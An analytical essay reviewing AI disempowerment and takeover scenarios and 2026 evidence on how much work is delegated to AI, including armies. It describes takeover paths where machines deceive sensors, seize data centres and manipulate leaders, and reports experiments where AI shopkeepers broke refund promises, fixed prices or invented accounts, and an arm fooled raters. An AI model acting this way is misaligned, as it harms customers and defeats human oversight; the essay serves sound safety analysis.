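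Ngo suggests a different way to choose. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economists tend to ask what is worth doing given how people currently behave, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Property rights, for example, depend on courts that will punish a thief even when the punishment costs more than the theft. By this standard, a society should be most careful about delegating to AI the institutions that decide what happens when cooperation fails, even if they do only a small part of the society's work. These include courts, police, tax authorities and the armed forces that back them.

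He gives American manufacturing as an example of how a country can get this wrong. Companies moved production abroad because it was cheaper, and he says that even most US military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Every purchase could have been sensible and the country would still have lost much of its ability to manage without a rival. He concedes there is a case for such dependence, since it makes war more expensive for both sides. That argument seems weaker for a government that relies entirely on AI, because the AI might not depend on the government in return.

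One commenter replied that a country that wants to keep some industrial capacity can pay for it, which would cost less than restricting trade. A government could do the same with administration. A tax authority could let software process nearly all returns while paying enough trained staff to collect the most important taxes without it, and could make them practise every year. The staff would look wasteful in any year when the software worked, so the authority would have to hire them before it came under pressure to cut costs. This safeguard would therefore have to be among the first put in place, even though the 2025 account covers the state last.

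The state is a more practical place to start adding safeguards than culture, though there is also a case for starting with culture, because voters have to want a safeguard before a government will pay for it. In version 1d, the public is delighted with free houses while the DAOs build the facilities that will make them impossible to stop. Christiano doubts there will be a clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, and a well-staffed tax authority wouldn't help much if nobody believed it was needed. But people can keep trained staff as a precaution, as they do with fire brigades, without first agreeing that there is an emergency. Protecting culture as a whole would require people to agree on what they were protecting.

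## What had been delegated by late 2026

Surveys of AI adoption mostly count users. A law firm where one partner asks a chatbot to shorten her emails counts the same as a firm that lets software choose its clients, though only the second has delegated an important decision. The three accounts are about delegation, so a figure for use can't confirm or refute an order of events unless it also shows whether the AI advised, carried out work, decided or controlled resources.

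### Software engineering

The largest reported handover is in programming at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both companies sell AI coding tools and produced their own figures.

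AI writes a much larger share of the code at AI companies than elsewhere. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said that AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research had disputed an earlier claim of 90 per cent. Fortune also cites a study in *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions from the United States that it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub.

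In all these cases, the AI carries out the work. Anthropic's engineers still direct it and review the results, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Human review is now the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a program takes six hours to write and four to review. If AI writes it instantly, the job still takes four hours, so the firm works only 2.5 times as fast. To go faster, it has to shorten the review, perhaps by letting another AI system do most of it. The directors in Critch's story gave up their meetings with the automated chief executive for much the same reason.

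In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that comes closer to measuring delegation. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI may do large parts of a task under close human direction at AL3, and at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

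This is a rapid change, but "leads" overstates the role of a system that works on a task someone else has set. The figures come from Anthropic's reading of its own records, including staff messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

Anthropic has automated much of the supervision too. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of the roughly one billion decisions it analysed that month. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. The low rate of blocking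 could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their bad behaviour. Christiano's doubts about automated "immune systems" apply here because people examine so few of the flagged records.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment on 5 November 2026 after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant.

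Employees with access to the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's 1.9 measures something different, because a researcher can finish her own tasks much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on employees' impressions to measure how much work has moved to AI.

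METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to check because, as it discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

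These figures modestly favour version 1b of Critch's production web, where engineering is handed to AI first, over version 1a, where management is. Anthropic's code went from almost entirely human-written to mostly AI-written in little more than a year, and no comparable figure exists for its managers. But code is unusually easy to count. A manager who follows a chatbot's advice about whom to promote leaves no similar record, and version 1a begins with that sort of advice. Anthropic's engineers also still decide what to build and whether to accept the result, whereas the engineers in version 1b automate their own jobs.

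### Corporate management

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, puts the share at just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Six months earlier, just over 20 per cent of firms had expected to be using AI by then, so their predictions were fairly accurate.

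These figures aren't comparable with those from before November 2025, because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

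The share also depends on whether one counts firms or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. For example, if nine firms have 10 workers each, one has 110, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms use AI but employ 55 per cent of the workers. Surveys of individuals give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one from November 2025 in which about 41 per cent of people reported using generative AI for work.

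None of these figures shows whether AI makes management decisions. An Anthropic report from September 2025 seems more relevant. It found that three-quarters of companies working with Claude used it for "full task delegation", according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). But the examples are writing reports and software, and a manager can have AI write an entire report on which factory to close and still choose the factory herself.

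Some experiments have gone further than most firms by giving AI control of a small business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set the prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one run, Claude treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

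Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried a real shop in *Project Vend* (2025), where a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude failed to take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let employees talk it into discounts. It also told customers for a while to pay into an account it had made up, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer.

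By December 2025, newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses. Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive to supervise the AI shopkeeper, but the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused. This is a small warning to companies hoping to replace human review with a second AI system, at least if the two have the same weaknesses.

In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged to fix prices. Unlike the first shopkeeper, which failed because it was bad at business, this one pursued a proxy too well, which is the failure Christiano describes.

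In these experiments, researchers gave AI control of small sums to see what would happen. The results are evidence about what AI can manage, though they come from models that are now old. They don't show that companies have started to let AI control their budgets.

### Finance

In their fourth survey of AI in UK finance, published on 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms what their AI agents were allowed to do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents.

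| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Scope of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | Advising |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% | Carrying out |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Carrying out, with some deciding |
| Start and complete actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Deciding |

The rows total more than 100 per cent because one firm can have several kinds of agent. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, so one more firm would have raised that figure by half. Even counting plans for the next year, no more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Agents for office productivity and coding were the most common, which gives version 1b a little support from outside the AI companies.

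The results are self-reported and cover only the firms that took part, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Even so, large American firms seem to be similarly cautious. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a *Financial Times* report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that don't allow AI to decide on trades.

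The survey's figures can't be used to tell whether full autonomy rose or fell after the previous edition, in 2024. Both figures are 2 per cent, but the earlier one was a share of AI use cases, as The Stack reported, and the new one is a share of firms. If each of 100 firms had 50 uses for AI and made one of them fully autonomous, 2 per cent of use cases would be autonomous but 100 per cent of firms would have an autonomous system.

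Definitions matter at least as much. A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58 per cent of all the firms, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. The alliance's "autonomy" probably includes agents that act within fixed rules or ask for approval, which the British regulators count separately. The samples also differ, but British caution is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

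The British figures seem to contradict the production web, in which AI soon controls money. They fit Christiano's account better, because his investors lose control to advisers without giving them authority to trade. An 80 per cent share for decision support is therefore less reassuring than it looks, although the survey doesn't show how often people reject the advice. Older algorithms already place many orders on their own, so a low figure for AI agents doesn't mean that people make most trades.

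If firms let agents trade, supervising each agent separately may not be enough. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI trading programs responded to one another's moves and, without communicating, could arrive at behaviour that amounted to price manipulation. This is a version of Critch's worry that a group of systems can do harm that none of them would do alone.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke in November 2026 of a possible "new age of delegation". He added that financial firms have always delegated to agents whose interests differ from their own, which is close to Hanson's reply to Christiano. He favoured better governance and transparency over new regulation. That preference seems reasonable while most AI agents advise and people can question them, but it would be less reasonable if the agents traded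 faster than anyone could follow.

### Culture

In November 2025, the music-streaming company Deezer reported that its own detection software was identifying about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34 per cent of all the new tracks it received. These tracks accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70 per cent of that listening to be fraudulent, mostly bots playing tracks to collect royalties.

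Text shows a similar gap between how much AI work is published and how much of it people see. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector. It found that by late 2024 about half of new articles were mainly AI-written, after which the share levelled off. However, people wrote most of the articles in Google's search results. Detectors make mistakes, and many writers use AI to revise their own drafts, so the exact share is uncertain.

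By volume, AI had already taken over more of culture than of finance. It did so by adding to what people publish, often without replacing anyone audiences already listened to. The bots on Deezer are also a crude case of machines producing culture for other machines, though people run the scheme for money. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of production to matter more in future. None of these figures covers recommendation software, which may matter more than who made the songs and articles.

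*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to the question of influence. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. For example, a user might ask what to say to her partner and send the reply word for word.

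Severe cases were rare. The researchers found a serious potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in about one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about one in 6,000. At the rate for false beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 severe cases among them. Milder cases were much more common. Users also tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations higher than other conversations, so a company that trained its models on these ratings could make the problem worse.

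The study measures potential, because the researchers couldn't follow users to find out what they later believed or did. But it describes a kind of delegation that business surveys miss. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether she should leave her husband has handed over an important decision that no employer or ministry will record.

### State administration

Governments publish lists of their AI systems more readily than companies do. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 11 agencies. The agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and the number involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The inventories don't cover the armed forces.

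Each entry in an inventory counts as one use, whether the program summarises public comments or helps decide who receives a disability payment. If the number of entries doubles, agencies could therefore have transferred a large amount of authority or hardly any. Some growth may also come from agencies getting better at listing programs they already had.

British regulators give more detail about what they want AI to do. The FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", according to the National Law Review's *Agentic AI*. Its "market first responder" agent is meant to supervise the transaction reports of about 9,000 small firms, using data that arrive at a billion rows a day. The FCA is also building tools to help it oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms that come under its anti-money-laundering rules in 2028. The competition regulator already scans public tenders for signs of rigged bids.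 It says such technology "complements, rather than replaces" its legal and economic analysis.

Most of this is advice. Software finds suspicious cases, and officials decide what to do about them. But no official can read a billion rows a day, so the software largely determines which firms they investigate. Officials keep formal authority, but they may never get to use it against a type of fraud the software misses.

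The FCA's plans also bear on whether automation in business gives governments a reason to automate oversight. The regulator wants faster supervision while the firms it regulates are adopting AI, which fits that explanation. But the amount of data would be a reason to use software even if banks used none, and the FCA's main stated aim is to free its supervisors for more complex work. The two handovers are also close together, since the FCA is planning its own agents while very few of the firms it supervises have given theirs broad autonomy.

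### From adoption to loss of control

These figures can't show which sector went first, because Anthropic counts code, the Census Bureau counts firms, Deezer counts tracks, and American agencies count entries on a list. A larger percentage in one sector doesn't mean people there have given up more authority. A fair comparison would require asking the same question in each sector, such as what share of important decisions took effect without a person considering them. The British regulators' question about agents comes closest, but it covers only one industry in one country.

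Even a fair comparison would measure delegation, not loss of control, which also depends on whether people could still take the work back.

The sector that adopts AI first may not be the first where people can't undo the change. Programmers have handed over a great deal of work, but for now those who still review code probably know enough to write it themselves. British finance has delegated few decisions but may still find AI hard to remove. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that three companies provide 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested plans for leaving. Only 24 per cent claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from suppliers.

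Testing whether firms can still do the work without AI would be more informative than another count of users. The FCA already wants firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. It could ask a bank to approve loans for a week without AI and record how many applications its staff handled and how many mistakes they made. If the bank repeated the exercise every year, steadily worse results would show that it was losing the ability to take the work back, even if the AI's official level of autonomy never changed.

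## Where armed forces appear in these accounts

When Richard Ngo reread Christiano's *What failure looks like*, he wanted to know whether AI would have to control the armed forces before a failure became irrecoverable. The post mentions defence, which includes armed forces and the firms that supply them, in three short passages, but doesn't settle the question. Later texts give defence more space, but only one makes it central to the plot.

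### An order that goes nowhere

The first passage is Christiano's remark in Part I that states which slow down fall behind "economically and militarily". This could happen even if no army used AI, because a state whose economy grows more slowly than its rivals' can afford fewer ships and aircraft. Christiano doesn't say that anyone invades the weaker states, but the possibility of invasion might be enough to stop other governments from slowing down.

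In Part II, war is one of the shocks, along with natural disasters and cyberattacks, that could set off a chain of automation failures.

Only the third passage describes anything military being handed to AI. It comes from the version of Part II without a visible disaster, in which military leaders find that an automated institution ignores their order. They may panic and respond strongly, but their response can run into the same problem.

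Suppose a general orders a brigade to guard a port. An AI system assigns the trucks, releases the fuel and plans the route, but the trucks never leave. She sends the military police to find out why, and the same system assigns their trucks. Although the general let the system only carry out her decisions about where to send troops, she loses control if nobody else can carry them out any more.

The ignored order comes late in the post, but the automation behind it must have started much earlier. Christiano mentions militaries in the same sentence as the police and the bureaucracy and doesn't say which automates first.

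### Flash wars

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) tells both slow and fast stories. Versions 1a to 1c of the production web story are slow, and no national army hands anything to AI in them. The companies' facilities are "well-defended", and in 1c only a civil war could shut down the production web, but Critch doesn't describe the defences or say who would fight. He tells a separate story about war, which he classes as fast.

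In this "flash war", Country A builds AI that monitors foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons. Country B does the same, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. Critch gives two versions:

- **Without humans in the loop:** each country sets its system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. One day, Country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone.
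- **With humans in the loop:** people monitor the system's output, under public instructions to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions and misinforms one of the teams, and the war again kills everyone.

AI decides in the first version and only advises in the second. The human team is allowed to do nothing, but its only information about the attack comes from the system that has failed. The team's instructions also discourage doubt. They are public, presumably because a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy expects the team to carry it out.

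Critch accepts that one could call these wars accidents, and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But he thinks it also matters that the countries distrust each other, have no way to calm a crisis, and answer major threats with major threats. In an invented example, each country's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of reporting an attack that isn't happening, and any such report starts a war. With two countries, the chance of war over 50 years is about 10 per cent. If human teams reject half of the false reports, it falls to about 5 per cent. If ten countries adopt automatic retaliation instead of two, it rises to about 39 per cent. The example illustrates why limiting how many countries make such threats might be more useful than having people check each system's reports. Those people would help more if they had a second source of information.

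The flash war is a poor fit for gradual loss of control, because it needs only one handover. Humans could still run every factory, newspaper and ministry on the day it starts. Critch also describes a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other's citizens and leaders until nobody is left. He thinks a slow war gives people more chances to make peace, so extinction may be more likely in a flash war.

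Armed force appears again in version 1d of the production web, another fast story, when drones are used to encourage some leaders to give up their nuclear weapons. The drones apparently belong to one of the automated organisations (DAOs), and no government has delegated its defence to AI. The DAO uses the drones to remove the most destructive weapons that people could have turned against it.

By this point, the DAOs already do business throughout the economy, so they use armed force to protect a position they gained through trade. The three that cover the Earth with factories agree to divide the planet, and each fortifies its share in case of a future war with the others.

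### An army its commanders can't understand

Christiano published a second story in April 2021. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post, which he thought similar in many ways, reminded him to share it. It is the main exception to the claim that defence is a minor part of these accounts, because AI enters defence near the beginning and military rivalry later keeps people from turning back. The story has roughly five stages:

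1. AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It helps to write code, designs factories and robots, and invests in companies. Defence contractors use it to design drones, and it helps the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it. AI systems also design and test new AI systems.
2. People can no longer judge a factory design, an investment or a plan for war on its merits, so they judge by results.
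3. After some failures, people add more sensors and auditors. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives mainly decide how to delegate to AI. The army is now automated too.
4. Drones become capable of crimes that nobody can trace to a person, and cities need automated defences against them. New regulations, surveillance and automated law enforcement make attacks traceable again, though people don't understand how. Treaties between states prevent some of the worst offences.
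5. AI maintains the whole system of monitoring, and people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. Eventually machines disable or deceive the sensors, seize data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The stages follow one another, but everything in the first stage happens at roughly the same time. Christiano mentions factories and finance before defence, but this doesn't mean they are handed to AI first.

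AI is given more to do in defence as the story goes on. At first it designs weapons and advises on buying them, though people already expect it to manage drones in battle, because fights between automated forces would be too fast for humans to understand. By the third stage, automated procurement systems buy from fully automated contractors, and even the people in charge of the army can't understand it.

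Military fears and economic growth also reinforce each other. The boom frightens the American defence establishment, which no longer has any idea what a war would look like. It therefore prioritises keeping the boom going as fast as China's, since falling even a few years behind might make the United States irrelevant. A faster boom then makes the next war even harder to predict.

In one early failure, drones in a war game are supposed to protect a city but let the enemy take it, because they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine from outside. A police force that suppresses complaints fails in the same way. People fix the problem by also checking satellites and other indicators. A business can at least find out whether customers buy its products, but the automated army in the story has never fought a real war, so its commanders know only that American cities are safe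 in elaborate simulations.

For a while, people still understand enough to shut everything down, or to leave the new factories idle while experts investigate, and many of them are scared. But a country that stopped alone would have to accept "military irrelevance", and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. Christiano spent only part of a sentence on this problem in 2019, but in this account it is a large part of why frightened people don't stop.

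Christiano doesn't explain why the states in the story, which do make treaties, don't agree to slow down together. One possible reason is that people can tell the existing treaties work because nobody is dying, whereas a treaty to slow down would need inspectors who could tell what a factory was for. By the time states might want such a treaty, they might have nobody who could check it.

No major war happens in Christiano's story. One reader asked why. Rapid technological change can tempt countries to take risks because they have a temporary advantage, or think they do, and the reader suspected that the long absence of major wars might be partly luck. A war would shorten the story but not make it less worrying. In Christiano's account, people lose control because the systems meant to report trouble stop working, even though the army never visibly rebels.

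He thought this story assumed a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expected, and placed it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought society would probably cope much worse than it does in the story, with AI systems committing fraud and theft everywhere long before the end. He didn't offer the story as his best guess, so the prominence of defence in it isn't a forecast that armies will automate early.

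### A gamble in wartime

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition favours AI systems that are good at spreading, and that these will tend to be selfish. In the abstract, he blames competition among both corporations and militaries. But his illustrative story is mostly about companies, which first give AI their office work, then marketing campaigns, and eventually bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Militaries appear later, in an example about an arms race. The leaders of a country at war can give AI more autonomy, which would let it attack and retaliate on its own. They estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they do this, but they are certain to lose the war if they refuse and their enemy doesn't. Hendrycks thinks rational leaders might take this risk, even though it could kill everyone.

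Whether armed forces should give AI autonomy depends on how much worse it is to lose control than to lose the war. If autonomy guarantees victory as long as they keep control, it is worth the risk only if losing control is less than ten times as bad as defeat. If autonomy gives them only an even chance of winning, the limit falls to 5.5 times. For most countries facing defeat, human extinction surely exceeds that limit. But as Hendrycks points out, people at war often see it as a struggle for existence, and leaders who expect defeat to destroy their country may see little difference between the two outcomes.

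### Soldiers who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with what armed force can do to a state's own citizens. In the part of their 2025 paper about the state, they discuss police, intelligence services and the military together as the "security apparatus". They discuss it after tax revenue and before the legal system, but this is again only the order of presentation.

At present, the people in the security apparatus restrain governments in two ways. If a government badly mistreats its own forces, or the part of the population they come from, the forces may overthrow it or let someone else do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as organisations or as individuals. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, so it can't ignore them completely.

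States' need for soldiers has also given citizens bargaining power. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive partly because they relied on citizens for military service as well as labour and taxes. A state that wanted a motivated army drawn from the general population had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. A state loses that reason if machines can fight its wars.

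Soldiers' power to block an order by refusing it could weaken long before machines replace them all. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying regardless of the others, and a single refusal stops it. The order then succeeds only 12 per cent of the time. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the officers, it succeeds 59 per cent of the time, even though five people can still refuse. Real officers influence one another, and commanders can often replace those who refuse, so human forces are a less reliable restraint than this example suggests.

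Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance much wider and more accurate and to provide increasingly capable autonomous military units. A government might then predict unrest and stop it before it pressures institutions. In the milder version of their scenario, citizens would see less crime and petty corruption but lose protest and revolution as a last resort. The tasks handed to AI range from advising on who might cause trouble to using force.

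These accounts give competition between countries as one reason for states to adopt AI. A country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could be at a serious disadvantage against one that gives AI more power, and moving first could bring military advantages. Another reason is control, because AI systems that a government controls successfully don't build up power of their own or defy it out of personal conviction. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders protects citizens, but it also gives a government a reason to replace soldiers with AI.

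A legislature could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and such a system might restrain a government better than frightened conscripts do. But someone would have to prevent the government from changing the software, which would be harder if the government no longer needed soldiers.

In 2019, Christiano worried about an army that ignores its leaders, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about one that always obeys them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how large a role AI plays in security apparatuses, but this wouldn't distinguish the two dangers. Military exercises might do so, with one testing whether troops can carry out a lawful order with the software switched off, and another testing whether anyone can still stop an unlawful order with it switched on.

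### Four roles for defence

Defence can be a pressure to adopt AI, a sector people hand over to it, a trigger of collapse or a barrier to reversal. Fear of a rival can be a pressure, by persuading a government to adopt AI, or a barrier, by preventing it from giving AI up.

| Account | Appearance of defence | Scope of delegation | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | States that slow down fall behind militarily | None stated | Barrier |
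| | War sets off automation failures | None stated | Trigger |
| | An automated military ignores an order | Carrying out | Sector handed over, barrier |
| Critch, March 2021 | Flash war without humans in the loop | Deciding | Sector handed over, trigger |
| | Flash war with humans in the loop | Advising | Trigger |
| | Slow robot war | Carrying out, perhaps deciding | Sector handed over, trigger |
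| | Well-defended facilities, and the threat of civil war in 1c | Nobody delegates defence | Barrier |
| | Drones visit leaders in 1d | Nobody delegates defence | Barrier |
| Christiano, April 2021 | Fear of falling behind China | None needed | Pressure |
| | Automated contractors, procurement and army | Advising, later deciding | Sector handed over |
| | Cities need defences against drones | Carrying out, probably deciding | Pressure, sector handed over |
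| | Stopping alone means military irrelevance | None needed | Barrier |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Militaries compete, and leaders gamble in wartime | Deciding | Pressure |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Competition between states | None stated | Pressure |
| | AI replaces soldiers and police | Advising to deciding | Sector handed over, barrier |

The number of roles defence plays in an account is a poor guide to how much the account depends on it. Both of Christiano's stories use three of the four roles. But the 2019 post would lose little without its military passages, since its systems could still fail together after a natural disaster and its leaders could still lose control of the police. The April 2021 story would need another reason why a frightened country doesn't stop. The 2025 argument would still explain why a state might neglect its citizens, but it would be much less clear why they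 couldn't overthrow it.

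## Why defence plays a small part

In 2019, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano argued in the comments on *What failure looks like* about the absence of armies from the post. Shulman thought the post "systematically misleads readers" into believing that no robot army ever seizes control. He wrote that by that stage the only useful armies would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have more military force than people could overcome. As evidence that readers were being misled, he cited a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews took Part I to be about human irrelevance rather than extinction, and Part II to be about machines that are good at persuasion.

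Christiano agreed that Matthews had misread the word "influence". He had meant it to include control of the military, as a central example, but admitted that the word doesn't bring armies to mind. He also accepted that he hadn't made the end of the story clear, and that phrases like "lots of obvious destruction" were an understatement. But he stood by the scene in which a military order is ignored.

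He kept armies in the background mainly because of timing. People could lose control before AI is able to defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to take over than winning a straightforward war. He thought it would be far too late to do anything by the time robots were killing everyone, so he concentrated on the period before. He also worried that readers who pictured a war against all of humanity would see unity and stability as a solution, when these would only delay the loss of control.

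Christiano thought the image of robot armies also makes alignment look easier than it is. If the problem is that machines might go around killing people, the obvious solution is to build machines that don't, and he thought developers probably could. For example, they could train an AI system to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. In Part I, the videos still look fine after society has gone wrong, because the problems are too complicated for the people watching to understand.

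Shulman objected that Christiano had himself described how such training could fail, when an AI tampers with the camera instead of improving what it films. Christiano replied that he was describing the most likely failures, not every possible one. Since he thought catastrophe unlikely, he pictured failures that people had come close to avoiding, where they had at least prevented the crudest cheating. He also thought a weaker AI could usually catch tampering at an intermediate stage.

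Something like Shulman's example has happened in a laboratory. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using ratings from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. A second camera would have exposed the trick, so the case also fits Christiano's reply. But good ratings can evidently mislead people even about a task as simple as picking something up.

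By the end of the exchange, Shulman had accepted that AI could take over without an army, and could do so sooner. He still wanted readers to understand that AI ends up controlling "the means of coercive force". Christiano had called robot armies an important part of Part II and agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly after the events of Part I, perhaps within a year.

Neither of them discussed when the armies become robotic. If robot armies take over a year after Part I, somebody must have built and deployed them by then, probably during the period Christiano thought mattered most. His argument is a good reason not to centre the story on a battle, but a weaker reason to leave out the decisions that make the battle possible.

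Those decisions might not determine the outcome, though. Shulman doubted that the world would stay in the condition Part I describes. People with fairly well aligned AI would use it to improve alignment further and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do this would soon lose nearly everything else. The only lasting mixed outcome he could imagine was a patchwork in which, for example, AI systems take over the United States and China, including their armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army remain under human control. All three countries have automated their armies, but only Japan solved alignment in time.

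### Takeover without an army

Vanessa Kosoy asked why robot armies should matter even in Part II. She could easily imagine AI taking over mostly through persuasion and manipulation. It would eliminate people only as an afterthought, once it was in control and had machines to do their physical work. Even this might not take an army, because everyone might agree to "voluntary" euthanasia without understanding what it meant. Any fighting could be mostly between humans.

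If Kosoy is right, AI could gain the use of armed forces that have delegated nothing to it. A president who believes what an AI adviser tells her about a neighbouring country could order human officers and soldiers to invade it, and inspecting the army's software would reveal nothing unusual. The weakness of this scenario is that the AI would have to persuade almost everyone who commands troops. If it persuaded only some of them, they would have to defeat the others, so military force would still decide the outcome.

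It is harder to answer Richard Ngo's question of whether AI would need to control the armed forces or only basic infrastructure. He also asked how well AI systems would have to cooperate to stop people from attacking them one at a time.

Whether an army could keep a country fed if all its automated freight stopped probably depends on how long repairs take. Suppose, using invented figures, that shops and warehouses hold enough food for three weeks, and that it takes eight weeks to get enough lorries moving without the software. On half rations, people would eat four weeks' worth of food in that time, one week's worth more than is in stock. An army could close the gap by carrying an eighth of the normal supply. If repairs took 30 weeks, it would have to carry 40 per cent, which is probably more than any army could manage.

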